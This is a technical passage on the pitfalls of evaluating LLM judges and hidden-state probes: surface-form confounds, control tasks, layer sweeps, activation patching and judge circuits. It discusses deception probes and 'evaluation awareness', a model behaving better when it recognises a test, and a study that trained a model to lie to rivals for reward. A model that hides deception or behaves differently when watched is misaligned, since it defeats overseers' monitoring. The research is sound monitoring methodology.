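Chen and colleagues argue that agreement with human labels failed to reveal how much judges miss because the labels themselves are partly predictable from form. They trained three simple predictors on five public label sets that researchers use to test judges and reward models. The first predictor used only the length of a response, the second ten measures such as the amount of punctuation and the rate of hedging words, and the third short runs of characters.

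The best of these predictors picked the response that the labels favour in 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in RewardBench and its successor RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. Chance is 50%. The paper gives a range of 55 to 67% for all five datasets, but that range covers only these four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single responses rather than pairs, and the predictors barely beat chance on it.

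Runs of characters contain short words, so the last predictor had some access to content. But length alone is informative. RewardBench was designed to keep longer responses from having an advantage, and as a result, choosing the shorter response is right for 59.7% of its pairs.

On a set like this, a judge's agreement with the labels means little until the evaluator knows how often a crude rule agrees with them. Suppose a rule based on length matches the lawyers' labels for 68% of the car dealer's conversations, and a second group of lawyers matches them for 88%. A judge that matches 75% is only 7 points better than the rule, while the second group of lawyers is 20 points better.

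Labels become predictable in this way when they record how somebody produced a text. For example, an evaluator might instruct a chatbot to deceive in some answers and be honest in others, then use the instruction as the label. Any habit of style that the instruction causes will then predict the label. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case in a dataset that some of them had helped build, where surface form predicted 99.6% of the labels. This explanation doesn't fit MT-Bench, where the labels are votes by people who read the responses. The voters may have liked longer answers, in which case length is part of what the votes measure.

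RM-Bench came closest to chance, probably because it presents every pair in three different styles. Minimal edits offer similar protection because the original and edited answers share nearly all their words, but the two can still differ in length. If the edit adds a sentence disclosing the collision, a reading that responds only to length would move in the content arm and produce a high $R$. The evaluator can prevent this by replacing a harmless sentence of the same length with the disclosure.

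## Test whether a hidden-state probe has learned the format

When surface form predicts the labels, a probe is more at risk than P(Yes) of measuring form, because it is trained directly on the labels. If the deceptive answers in its training data share a layout, the probe can learn to detect the layout instead of deception.

### What a probe learns from its training data

The evaluator of the car dealer's chatbot might train a probe on 400 conversations that people have labelled deceptive or honest. Given the hidden state $h$ for each one, logistic regression finds weights $w$ (perhaps 4,096 of them) and a constant $b$ that make

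$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

high for the deceptive conversations and low for the honest ones, with a penalty on large weights. A simpler probe, the kind that Cox and colleagues used, takes the difference between the two classes' average hidden states as $w$.

A probe with more weights than training examples can fit its training labels perfectly even if they are random, so the evaluator has to score it on new conversations. High accuracy there shows only that the hidden state contains something that correlates with the labels. Suppose 90% of the deceptive conversations come from the evaluator's own scripts, which show the repair record as a table, and 90% of the honest ones come from real chat logs, which show it as plain text. A probe that detects only tables will be right 90% of the time.

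If two labels agree on every training example, you can't tell from those examples which one a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model earns a reward for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same. A probe trained to find the true bit in ally conversations alone had an AUC of 0.006 on rival conversations, meaning that when it compared a conversation whose bit was 1 with one whose bit was 0, it nearly always ranked them in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same hidden states, though it also had about twice as many training examples and may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Without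 the second probe, the first result would have looked like evidence that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

A probe of the deception judge has the same problem if the evaluator trains it only on easy conversations. In those conversations, the correct label, the judge's verdict and the word "Yes" coincide, so a probe that reads the position just before the verdict may detect only which word comes next. Jayabahu separated the word from the answer by drawing two letters at random for each item and telling the model which letter stood for which answer. To separate the judge's verdict from the correct label, the evaluator also needs conversations that the judge gets wrong.

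### Benchmark questions and user requests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It concerns safety researchers because a model that recognizes tests could behave better in them than elsewhere. Researchers commonly look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, often with lettered options. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) independently varied whether a prompt was a test and how it was formatted to find out which one such a probe detects.

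The crossing gives four groups of prompts. The benchmark questions come from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the ordinary requests are the opening messages in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The third group consists of ShareGPT requests that the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as multiple-choice questions or word problems. The fourth group, casual prompts from an evaluation, consists of the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT requests 113, so Devbunova sampled the requests to match the questions' lengths, leaving 1,076 of each.

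Devbunova trained logistic probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state at the last token. The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and ordinary requests only, and the crossed probe from all four groups. These are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
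| MuTual, first line | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT, rewritten | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format in all four groups. Other layers gave almost the same result, classifying 94.3 to 94.6% of the rewritten requests as evaluation. When DeepSeek rewrote the requests in a formal academic tone but left them as free text, the share stayed near zero, so neither formality nor rewriting by a language model explains the 94.5%.

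The rewrites also needed checking, because some early ones contained answers, for instance in a field marked "Answer:". The probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation at first, and 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

The experiment shows that accuracy on the usual contrast can't distinguish a probe for evaluation from a probe for layout. It couldn't show that models lack evaluation awareness, and Devbunova doesn't claim that they do. Lettered options are good evidence of a test, so a model with a real concept of evaluation might apply that concept to the rewritten requests.

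### Did crossed training repair the probe?

Devbunova concludes that the crossed probe learned the underlying concept. But both groups of deployment prompts come from ShareGPT, and neither group of evaluation prompts does, so a probe that instead recognized the subject matter of ShareGPT requests in either format could produce every number in the last column.

The perfect score on MuTual makes this more plausible. The first line of a dialogue, without the question that follows it in the original test, contains little that could reveal an evaluation. These lines are also shorter than the other prompts, since Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard contrast. The 80/20 split between training and test prompts may have made the crossed probe's task even easier. The paper doesn't mention keeping a request and its rewrite on the same side of the split, so a test prompt could have appeared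 in training in its other format, with the same label.

Devbunova also tested both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests that neither probe had seen in training. Both probes classified every prompt as deployment. Devbunova concludes that such probes aren't general safety monitors. The result also counts against the idea that the crossed probe detects evaluation, but it isn't decisive, because a bare harmful request may contain no sign that it is part of a test.

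A better fix would use the same material for every combination of label and format. For the deception probe, the evaluator could write four versions of each scenario, with either a deceptive or an honest answer and with the repair record as either a table or plain text. Then neither the scenario nor the layout would predict the label.

The test data also need to be matched in source and format. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator, which removed most differences in source and format from the training data. They tested the probe by comparing real user requests from WildChat with prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of the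 six models, but a direction that responds to the style of either dataset could also produce that result.

### Six controls

No single control removes every rival explanation. The first two test whether the probe could have scored well on arbitrary labels, and the others test whether it depends on form or source:

| Control | Procedure | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, at least 200 times | The procedure is so flexible that it would score well with any labels |
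| Control task | Give each scenario one random label, and train the same kind of probe to predict it for new answers in that scenario | The probe recognizes scenarios and has memorized their labels |
| Surface baseline | Predict the real labels from length, layout and word counts alone | The text's form is enough to get the same score |
| Regressing out | Remove what surface features predict about the hidden state, then retrain the probe | The probe depends on those features |
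| Split by source | Keep everything from one source on the same side of the split | The probe recognizes the source |
| New format | Test on a layout that never appeared in training | The probe depends on the layouts in its training data |

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses shuffled labels as a control for a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, shuffling the labels 200 times for each layer. The accuracy with the real labels has to beat the scores that the same procedure gets with shuffled ones. Shuffling doesn't detect format confounds, because it also breaks the link between label and format, so a probe that detects only tables would pass easily.

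On small datasets, a probe's AUC can vary widely by chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) applied a probe trained on another dataset to 170 claims that a model had extracted from altered biographies. The probe separated claims with the original year from claims with the altered one with an AUC of 0.98 at the last layer. Yen then replaced the probe's weights with random numbers 1,000 times, and 95% of these random directions had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91, so even an AUC of 0.85 would have been within the range expected by chance.

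*Control tasks.* These come from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, who studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

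| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network can memorize so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

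The random labels should be assigned according to whatever the probe might memorize, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies probes at many positions in a model's reasoning, and the real label is more common at some positions than at others. One control task gives all hidden states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position to show whether a probe can separate the classes once position no longer helps.

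A probe can score high on a control task even if it learns little by itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had found to learn little reached 74.48% on a control task. The paper suggests that hidden states can contain enough information to solve a random task. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for further tests, but it doesn't prove that the probe memorized its labels.

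*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a set of 400 prompts that several studies of evaluation awareness use for testing. A classifier that only counted words separated tests from real requests with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone and 0.515 for shuffled labels. Words like "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "me" indicated a real request. A high score on such a set is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects evaluation, because word counts alone can produce one. Noël points out that the result doesn't make the word counter better than the probes, since it was trained on these prompts and they weren't.

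The comparison is more informative on items whose surface features are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to identify three properties of the capability a user's request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes got all three right 60.45% of the time, while three text classifiers did so between 35.91% and 38.64% of the time.

A baseline can also be a probe on the output of a separate language model that encodes the text. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on a model's hidden states to predict which tasks the model prefers, and trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder. Both probes rated benign tasks above harmful ones. When the prompt gave Gemma 3 27B an evil persona, the probe on Gemma's hidden states began to rate harmful tasks higher,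 but the probe on the encoder's output did not. The text of the conversation therefore doesn't easily explain the reversal.

*Regressing surface features out.* Let $s$ be a list of surface features, such as the answer's length and whether the record is a table. The evaluator fits a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from $s$ on the training data, and subtracts the prediction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (A s + a)$$

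A new probe is then trained on $\tilde{h}$. The subtraction removes only the linear effects of the listed features. The test also fails when a feature and the label nearly coincide. If every deceptive conversation has a table and no honest one does, subtracting the effect of tables also subtracts the average difference between deceptive and honest answers, so a sound probe will drop to chance along with a faulty one.

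Jayabahu removed the direction that separates the two answer tokens and retrained the probe. The AUC for one Llama model went from 0.998 to 0.997, so the probe didn't depend on that direction. Gilg and colleagues removed the direction their first probe had found, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The later probes were nearly as accurate on familiar topics, but their accuracy on new topics fell sharply. Many directions can predict the labels in one dataset, and most were shortcuts tied to particular topics.

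*Splitting by source.* Gilg and colleagues measured how much their main probe depended on topic by leaving each topic out of training in turn. The probe's correlation with the model's preferences fell from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen 3.5 122B. These drops are small enough to show that topic doesn't explain most of the probe's accuracy.

Paired texts also have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Yen's training data consisted of pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split separated pairs, accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, far below chance, because the probe gave the test text the label of its match in the training set. Keeping pairs together raised accuracy to 56%. In Devbunova's data, paired texts have the same label, so separating them would raise accuracy and the leak would be harder to notice.

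The probe should be tested on a new format. For deception, the test set should include honest text that looks like a lie. *Position* (2026) applied existing deception probes to obvious sarcasm, deceptive lines the model had to translate, and lines it recited as an actor. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive.

An evaluator comparing formats should apply one fixed probe to all of them. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. A single probe applied to all 14 had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000, while probes retrained for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which makes the wording seem to matter much more. But when Jayabahu changed the game so that the model had to infer the bit, a fixed probe failed and a retrained one worked, so it's worth reporting results from both.

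A probe's results also depend on the wording of its training prompts. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and built a probe from each of the 36 combinations. Across four Qwen2.5 models, scores from one probe rose with model size (a correlation of 0.94), while scores from another fell (−0.82). Noël estimates that comparing models reliably would take about nine such combinations, while most studies use one.

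### Where to read the probe

The evaluator also has to decide which token's hidden state to use. The main options are the last token of the text, a template token at the boundary between turns, the tokens of the exact answer, and a summary over many tokens (pooling).

The tokens at the turn boundary seem nearly interchangeable. Gilg and colleagues compared the marker that closes the user's turn, the token that names the assistant, and the line break before the reply, and on Gemma the correlations differed by less than 0.01. Averaging over the tokens of the task description was clearly worse.

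Studies of truthfulness disagree about whether to read the last token or pool across tokens. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that in three models, without a chat template, the last token's score separated true from false answers better than the highest score over all tokens. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared the last token with an average and chose the average, but it had first selected the five layers where averaging worked best, which gave averaging an advantage.

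One position can also miss a signal that another contains. In Heidari and colleagues' largest model, Nemotron 49B, the last token separated evaluation from deployment only in the earliest layers and was near chance after that. The average over tokens separated them in the middle layers too. An evaluator who read only the last token in the middle layers would have concluded that the model didn't represent the difference.

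What a probe can decode just before the answer depends on how the tokenizer splits the answer. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small networks to add three-digit numbers. A probe just before the answer could decode all three digits of the sum if the network wrote it as a single token, but only the first if the network wrote one digit at a time. A judge that writes "85" as two tokens may likewise not yet represent the 5 when it is about to write the 8, although these networks were far smaller than any judge.

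The safest way to find the position is by its token, such as the marker that ends the user's turn. Jayabahu warns that counting back three tokens from the end leads to different kinds of token in Llama and Gemma, because Llama's header for the assistant's turn is longer. Padding can also shift a stored position.

If the judge reasons first, there may be thousands of positions to choose from. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to rank them without labels. The method uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce. The evaluator lists words related to the property, and a position's *loudness* is the log of the total probability that the lens gives to those words.

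Dimofte and colleagues tested this on two models that reasoned about moving through a grid, using probes that predicted the next move. In gpt-oss-20b, a linear probe trained on random positions was right 75.1% of the time at the loudest positions and 65.5% of the time at random ones, compared with 25% for chance. Accuracy was also higher at loud positions than at the punctuation at the ends of sentences. Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer, since the loudest layer in gpt-oss-20b was not clearly better than a middle one.

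For the deception judge, the list might include "mislead", "conceal" and "honest". The loudest positions may be those where the judge is about to write one of these words, whatever its verdict. When Dimofte and colleagues removed every direction word and the two tokens on either side of it, accuracy still rose with loudness. Their evidence covers one kind of task, and a second test, on the contents of the grid, was inconclusive because the probes could barely decode those contents.

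### The best of 128 probes

Without such a ranking, researchers usually run a sweep, in which they train a probe for each combination of layer and position and keep the best. With 32 layers and four positions, that makes 128 probes. If none of them detects anything and the evaluator tests each on 100 conversations, their accuracies will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the 128 results were independent, the best would reach about 63% on average.

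Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the actual inflation is smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that choosing the best of 12 layers inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found no consistent inflation from tuning its probes.

Picking the best layer inflates a probe's result more when the signal is weak. Studies of evaluation awareness often report how far the AUC at the best layer is from 0.5. For Qwen2.5 7B, one published distance was 0.190. Noël rebuilt that probe with the labels scrambled in its training pairs, picked the best layer in the same way, and got an average distance of 0.203 or 0.220, depending on how the prompt was rendered. When Noël resampled the test items, the position of the best layer also typically moved across about a quarter of the network, so an evaluator should plot the result for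 every layer instead of reporting only the best one.

The remedy is to use three sets of conversations: one to train the probes, one to choose the layer and position, and one to measure accuracy, used only once, at the end. When there are too few examples for three sets, *nested cross-validation* serves the same purpose by repeating the selection inside each training portion. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used this method with 444 programming tasks and 50 splits. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the splits. Another option is to fix the layer in advance. Sadeghi and Becker chose one slightly before the middle of each network, and in a later sweep its average AUC was within 0.004 of the best.

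To test a new format, the evaluator must also keep that format out of the data used to pick the layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical statements in textbook language and tested them on other styles of writing. The AUC fell by an average of 0.095 from textbook language to the other styles when the researchers used the test results to pick the best layer for each style, and by 0.160 when they picked the layer using textbook language alone. An evaluator who doesn't know which formats a probe will be used on should expect the larger drop.

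## Decide what to conclude when hidden states and verdicts disagree

A probe can pass its controls and still contradict the judge. Suppose the judge of the car dealer's chatbot gives P(Yes) = 0.04 for the answer about the passed inspection, while a probe on the hidden state at the same position puts the chance of deception at 0.90, and the lawyers agree with the probe. The probe was trained on the lawyers' labels, which the judge was never given, so the probe's accuracy supports only the claim that the hidden state contains information that predicts those labels. It doesn't establish that the judge noticed the deception and failed to report it.

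### Decoding, influence and use

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, keep three claims apart. For the deception judge, they would be:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A classifier can predict the lawyers' labels from the hidden state | A probe that beats its controls on new conversations |
| Influence | Changing the hidden state at that position changes the verdict | An intervention in the running network, compared with a control edit |
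| Use | The judge relied on the information that the probe reads | An edit limited to that information, which moves the verdict as predicted |

Decoding and influence can both hold at one position without use. This is easiest to see at the last layer, where the gap between the verdict logits is $(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h_T$ and the probe computes $w \cdot h_T + b$ from the same state. Moving the state by an amount $\alpha$ along $w$ changes the two results by

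$$\Delta_{\text{probe}} = \alpha\, w \cdot w, \qquad \Delta_{\text{verdict}} = \alpha\, (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot w$$

If $w$ is perpendicular to $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$, changing the final-layer hidden state along $w$ doesn't change the verdict gap. The probe can then identify every deceptive answer from a part of the state that has no effect on the verdict. Replacing the whole state would still change the verdict, because other parts of the state affect it. In earlier layers, a direction can also affect the verdict through later layers, so the evaluator has to run an experiment to measure its effect.

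### Activation patching, step by step

The usual way to test for influence is *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from one run into another. It needs two versions of a conversation that get different verdicts. In one, the chatbot says the car has never been in an accident, and in the other it discloses the collision.

1. Run the judge on the false answer, and save the hidden state at the last position after each layer. The verdict is Yes.
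2. Run the judge on the honest answer. The verdict is No.
3. Run it on the honest answer again, but after layer $l$ replace the hidden state at the last position with the saved one. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
4. Record the new verdict and the logit gap $g = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$.
5. Repeat this for other layers and other pairs.

The share of the original difference that the patch restores is

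$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{honest}}}{g_{\text{false}} - g_{\text{honest}}}$$

Suppose a judge with 32 layers has a gap of 2.0 for the false answer and −3.0 for the honest one. Patching after layer 8 might give a gap of −2.9, a recovery of 0.02, because later layers still take in the disclosure from earlier positions. Patching after layer 18 might give 0.5, a recovery of 0.70 and a verdict of Yes. Patching after layer 32 always gives 2.0, because the final hidden state at this position alone determines the logits. Since patching always works by the last layer, the informative result is how early it starts to work.

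The evaluator should also patch in the state from a different honest conversation, which should leave the verdict at No. Even with that control, the patch copies thousands of numbers at once, including any information about length, wording and the next token. The experiment can therefore show that replacing the state is enough to change the verdict, but not which part of the state matters.

### Fifty judges on misleadingly attractive answers

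Mukherjee and Sitaram studied decoding and influence in the same judges. Their main test used the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse of two answers looks better on the surface. They ran 50 open judges from 21 model families and trained a probe for each one on human labels. These are the average rates of agreement with those labels:

| Reading | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Verdict, unadjusted for order | 0.483 |
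| Verdict, averaged over both orders | 0.456 |
| Rule: prefer the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.846 |
| Probe after removing surface features | 0.686 |
| The same, with shuffled labels | 0.507 |

On the adversarial pairs, 72% of the judges did worse than chance. The judges weren't incompetent in general, since their median agreement on an easy set was 0.89.

The increase from 0.456 to 0.846 overstates how much the hidden states add. A rule that only compares lengths reaches 0.799, so the full probe beats it by less than five points. The probe also learned from labels, which the verdict didn't have. An evaluator who learned from the labels only that these verdicts are usually wrong could reverse them all and get 0.544.

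The more useful figure is 0.686, from a probe trained after regressing out nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. It is 18 points above the control with shuffled labels, about half the margin by which the original probe beat chance. In a separate test on pairs with balanced lengths, a probe scored almost the same, 0.684, while the verdict scored 0.482. So the hidden states contain information that predicts human preferences beyond the features Mukherjee and Sitaram measured, and a probe can decode it.

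How much a probe helped depended heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Accuracy from length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
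| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

Across the eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between the length rule's accuracy in predicting the labels and the gain from a simpler probe was 0.90. Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend measuring the length rule's accuracy first and reading hidden states only where it is roughly 0.75 or more. But those are also the benchmarks where a probe can gain most by learning a surface pattern, so the correlation doesn't show that the probes recover a hidden assessment.

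They also tested judges that rate one answer at a time against a rubric, where there is no second answer to be longer or to come first. They predicted that the probe would have no advantage, and it had none. On one set of ratings in Indian languages, the correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judges' own scores and 0.017 for the probe. On the other set, the correlations were 0.013 and −0.053. This supports the prediction only weakly, because neither the judges' scores nor the probe tracked the human scores on either set. With correlations this close to zero and only 80 human ratings per set, the test couldn't have shown which was better.

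### When patching starts to work

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the patching experiment on 41 of the 50 judges. They gave each judge pairs of answers and, at each of ten depths, replaced its hidden state with the one from a run with the answers in the opposite order. For each judge, they recorded the shallowest depth at which the patch changed the verdict on more than half the pairs. The median was 0.58 of the way through the network, or about layer 19 of 32.

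They compared this with the depth at which a *lens* could read the verdict. A lens applies the network's output step directly to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, to show which verdict token scores highest. The lens first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 0.91. Patching worked at an earlier depth than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

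The two results are compatible, because a middle layer can hold information in a form that later layers use but the output step can't yet decode. If a lens applied halfway through the network shows no verdict, the judge may still have formed one. The depths are approximate because there were only 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and they apply only to comparisons of two answers. For rubric ratings, the decisive depth was between 0.9 and 1.0.

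Patching shows that the hidden state influences the verdict, but it replaced the whole hidden state, not just the part that the probe reads. If the probe and the verdict depended on the same information, how early a judge's verdict formed might be related to how much the judge gained from the probe. The correlation between them was 0.06. Mukherjee and Sitaram state that they haven't shown that the judge uses the information the probe reads.

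### A shared evaluating part with separate output parts

Even if the judge uses the information, something may distort it on the way to the verdict. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes where this happens. According to the paper, judges compute an assessment in a part of the network that serves every answer format, and separate parts turn it into a rating or a Yes or No. One of its examples is a pair of sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma 3 12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, yet answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. (A 3 is the middle of the scale, so the two answers conflict less than a 5 and a "No" would.)

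The study covered five models and five tasks: judging grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, similarity, the sentiment of reviews, and the helpfulness of responses. To find the relevant parts, the researchers needed to test connections between components of the network, and Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidates for the grammar task alone. Patching each one separately would take too long. They used a shortcut that estimates the effect of every patch from a single backward pass:

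$$\text{effect} \approx (S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla R$$

$S$ is the sending component's output on one of two texts ("clean" and "corrupted") whose correct ratings are opposite, and $\nabla R$ is how strongly the expected rating responds to the receiving component's input. The researchers then checked the estimates by restoring the highest-scoring connections in an actual run. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

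They traced the connections the model used for two prompts about the same texts, one asking for a rating and one for a category. They treated connections that appeared in both as the shared evaluating part, and the rest as the output parts. For grammar in Gemma 3 12B, three of the 17 attention heads they analysed were shared, nine appeared only for ratings and five only for Yes-or-No answers.

A shared part might be essential for everything the model does. One test of this was to switch off the part by setting its components' outputs to zero, then compare the loss of accuracy on knowledge questions with the loss from switching off equally many random components. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48% with the shared part switched off, and to 20% with the random components switched off. The shared part was therefore less important for clinical knowledge than a random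 selection of components.

The separation failed in Gemma 3 12B, the model that supplied the boy-and-lake example. Switching off its "evaluating" part reduced clinical accuracy from 79% to 18%, while switching off random components reduced it to 56%, so the "evaluating" part is also used for other tasks. In the same model, the top 200 connections recovered almost none of the difference in rating for sentiment and helpfulness. The separation held only partly in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off its shared part reduced accuracy on true-or-false claims from 78.5% to 47.5%, about as much as switching off random components did, and its connections for sentiment never recovered more than about 40% of the difference in rating.

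### Moving an assessment from one format to another

The most direct test in *Judge Circuits* patches across formats. The researchers took a text that the model rated highly, saved the activity of the shared part, and copied it into a run where the model would otherwise have given a negative categorical verdict, such as "No". If the shared part carries the assessment, the verdict should become positive. These are the percentages that did, rounded to whole numbers:

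| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100* | 92* | 25* | 15 | 0 |
| Entailment | 99 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Similarity | 100 | 5 | – | 50 | 97 |
| Sentiment | 66 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Helpfulness | 100 | 41 | 22* | 8* | 5* |

An asterisk marks a figure from 26 pairs or fewer. The transfer changed more than half of the verdicts in only seven of the 24 combinations, and five of those seven come from Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the output parts. For instance, entailment has three competing labels, and the transferred activity may not favour one clearly enough. The researchers also acknowledge that the shared part's activity may itself be specific to a format in those cases.

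Other results in the paper make that possibility hard to dismiss. The researchers subtracted activity on low-rated texts from activity on high-rated ones and added the resulting direction to the hidden states. A direction from the grammar task raised Qwen2.5 7B's average entailment rating from 2.75 to 4.94. But a direction computed from Yes-or-No prompts about similarity lowered its similarity ratings from 2.86 to 2.08. The same test in Gemma 3 27B left similarity ratings at about 3.7. If the direction captured an assessment that didn't depend on format, adding it should have raised the ratings in both cases, unless the rating output blocked the effect.

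They also ran the patching test in reverse, copying activity from a confident "Yes" into a rating prompt. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the predicted rating rose to 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs. Even in Qwen2.5 7B, where nearly every transfer in the other direction had worked, the rating rose to 4 or 5 in at most 6.4% of pairs, and the average grammar rating fell by 0.64.

For Qwen2.5 7B, there is good evidence that activity from a rating prompt can determine a categorical verdict. For most of the other combinations, the separate output parts plausibly explain the inconsistent answers, but the transfer test didn't confirm this. An evaluator who repeats the test should also transfer activity from a low-rated text. If that also turns "No" into "Yes", the edit pushes the network towards "Yes" regardless of the assessment the activity carries.

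### Fluency scores that disagree with experts

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found an even wider gap between scores and probes. They used SummEval, which contains 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems generated from 100 articles. Three experts rated the summaries on four criteria. The judges were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Each judge's score was the expected rating over the tokens "1" to "5", rounded to a whole number. The probes read the hidden state at the same position, in a late layer.

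The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. These results come from 320 summaries outside the probes' training data, compared with the median expert rating:

| Criterion | Gemma 3, score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.590 | 0.679 |
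| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.555 | 0.532 | 0.615 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.581 | −0.106 | 0.587 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.578 |

Gemma used the wrong part of the scale for fluency, which explains most of the apparent reversal between its hidden states and its verdicts. Across the whole dataset, the median expert gave 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency, and Gemma's score matched the experts' on only 13%, usually because it was lower. Before rounding, its scores still had a positive rank correlation with the experts' (0.251), so it put the summaries in roughly the right order, though not very accurately.

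The reason may be that the summaries are entirely in lower case, which Haldar and colleagues mention as a possible contributing factor. The prompt defined fluency partly as having no formatting problems or capitalization errors, so a judge that followed the definition literally would mark every summary down, which the experts apparently didn't do. Crowd workers also disagreed with the experts on fluency, with an alpha of −0.39, so the problem isn't limited to language models. Restoring the capital letters and scoring the summaries again would be an easy test.

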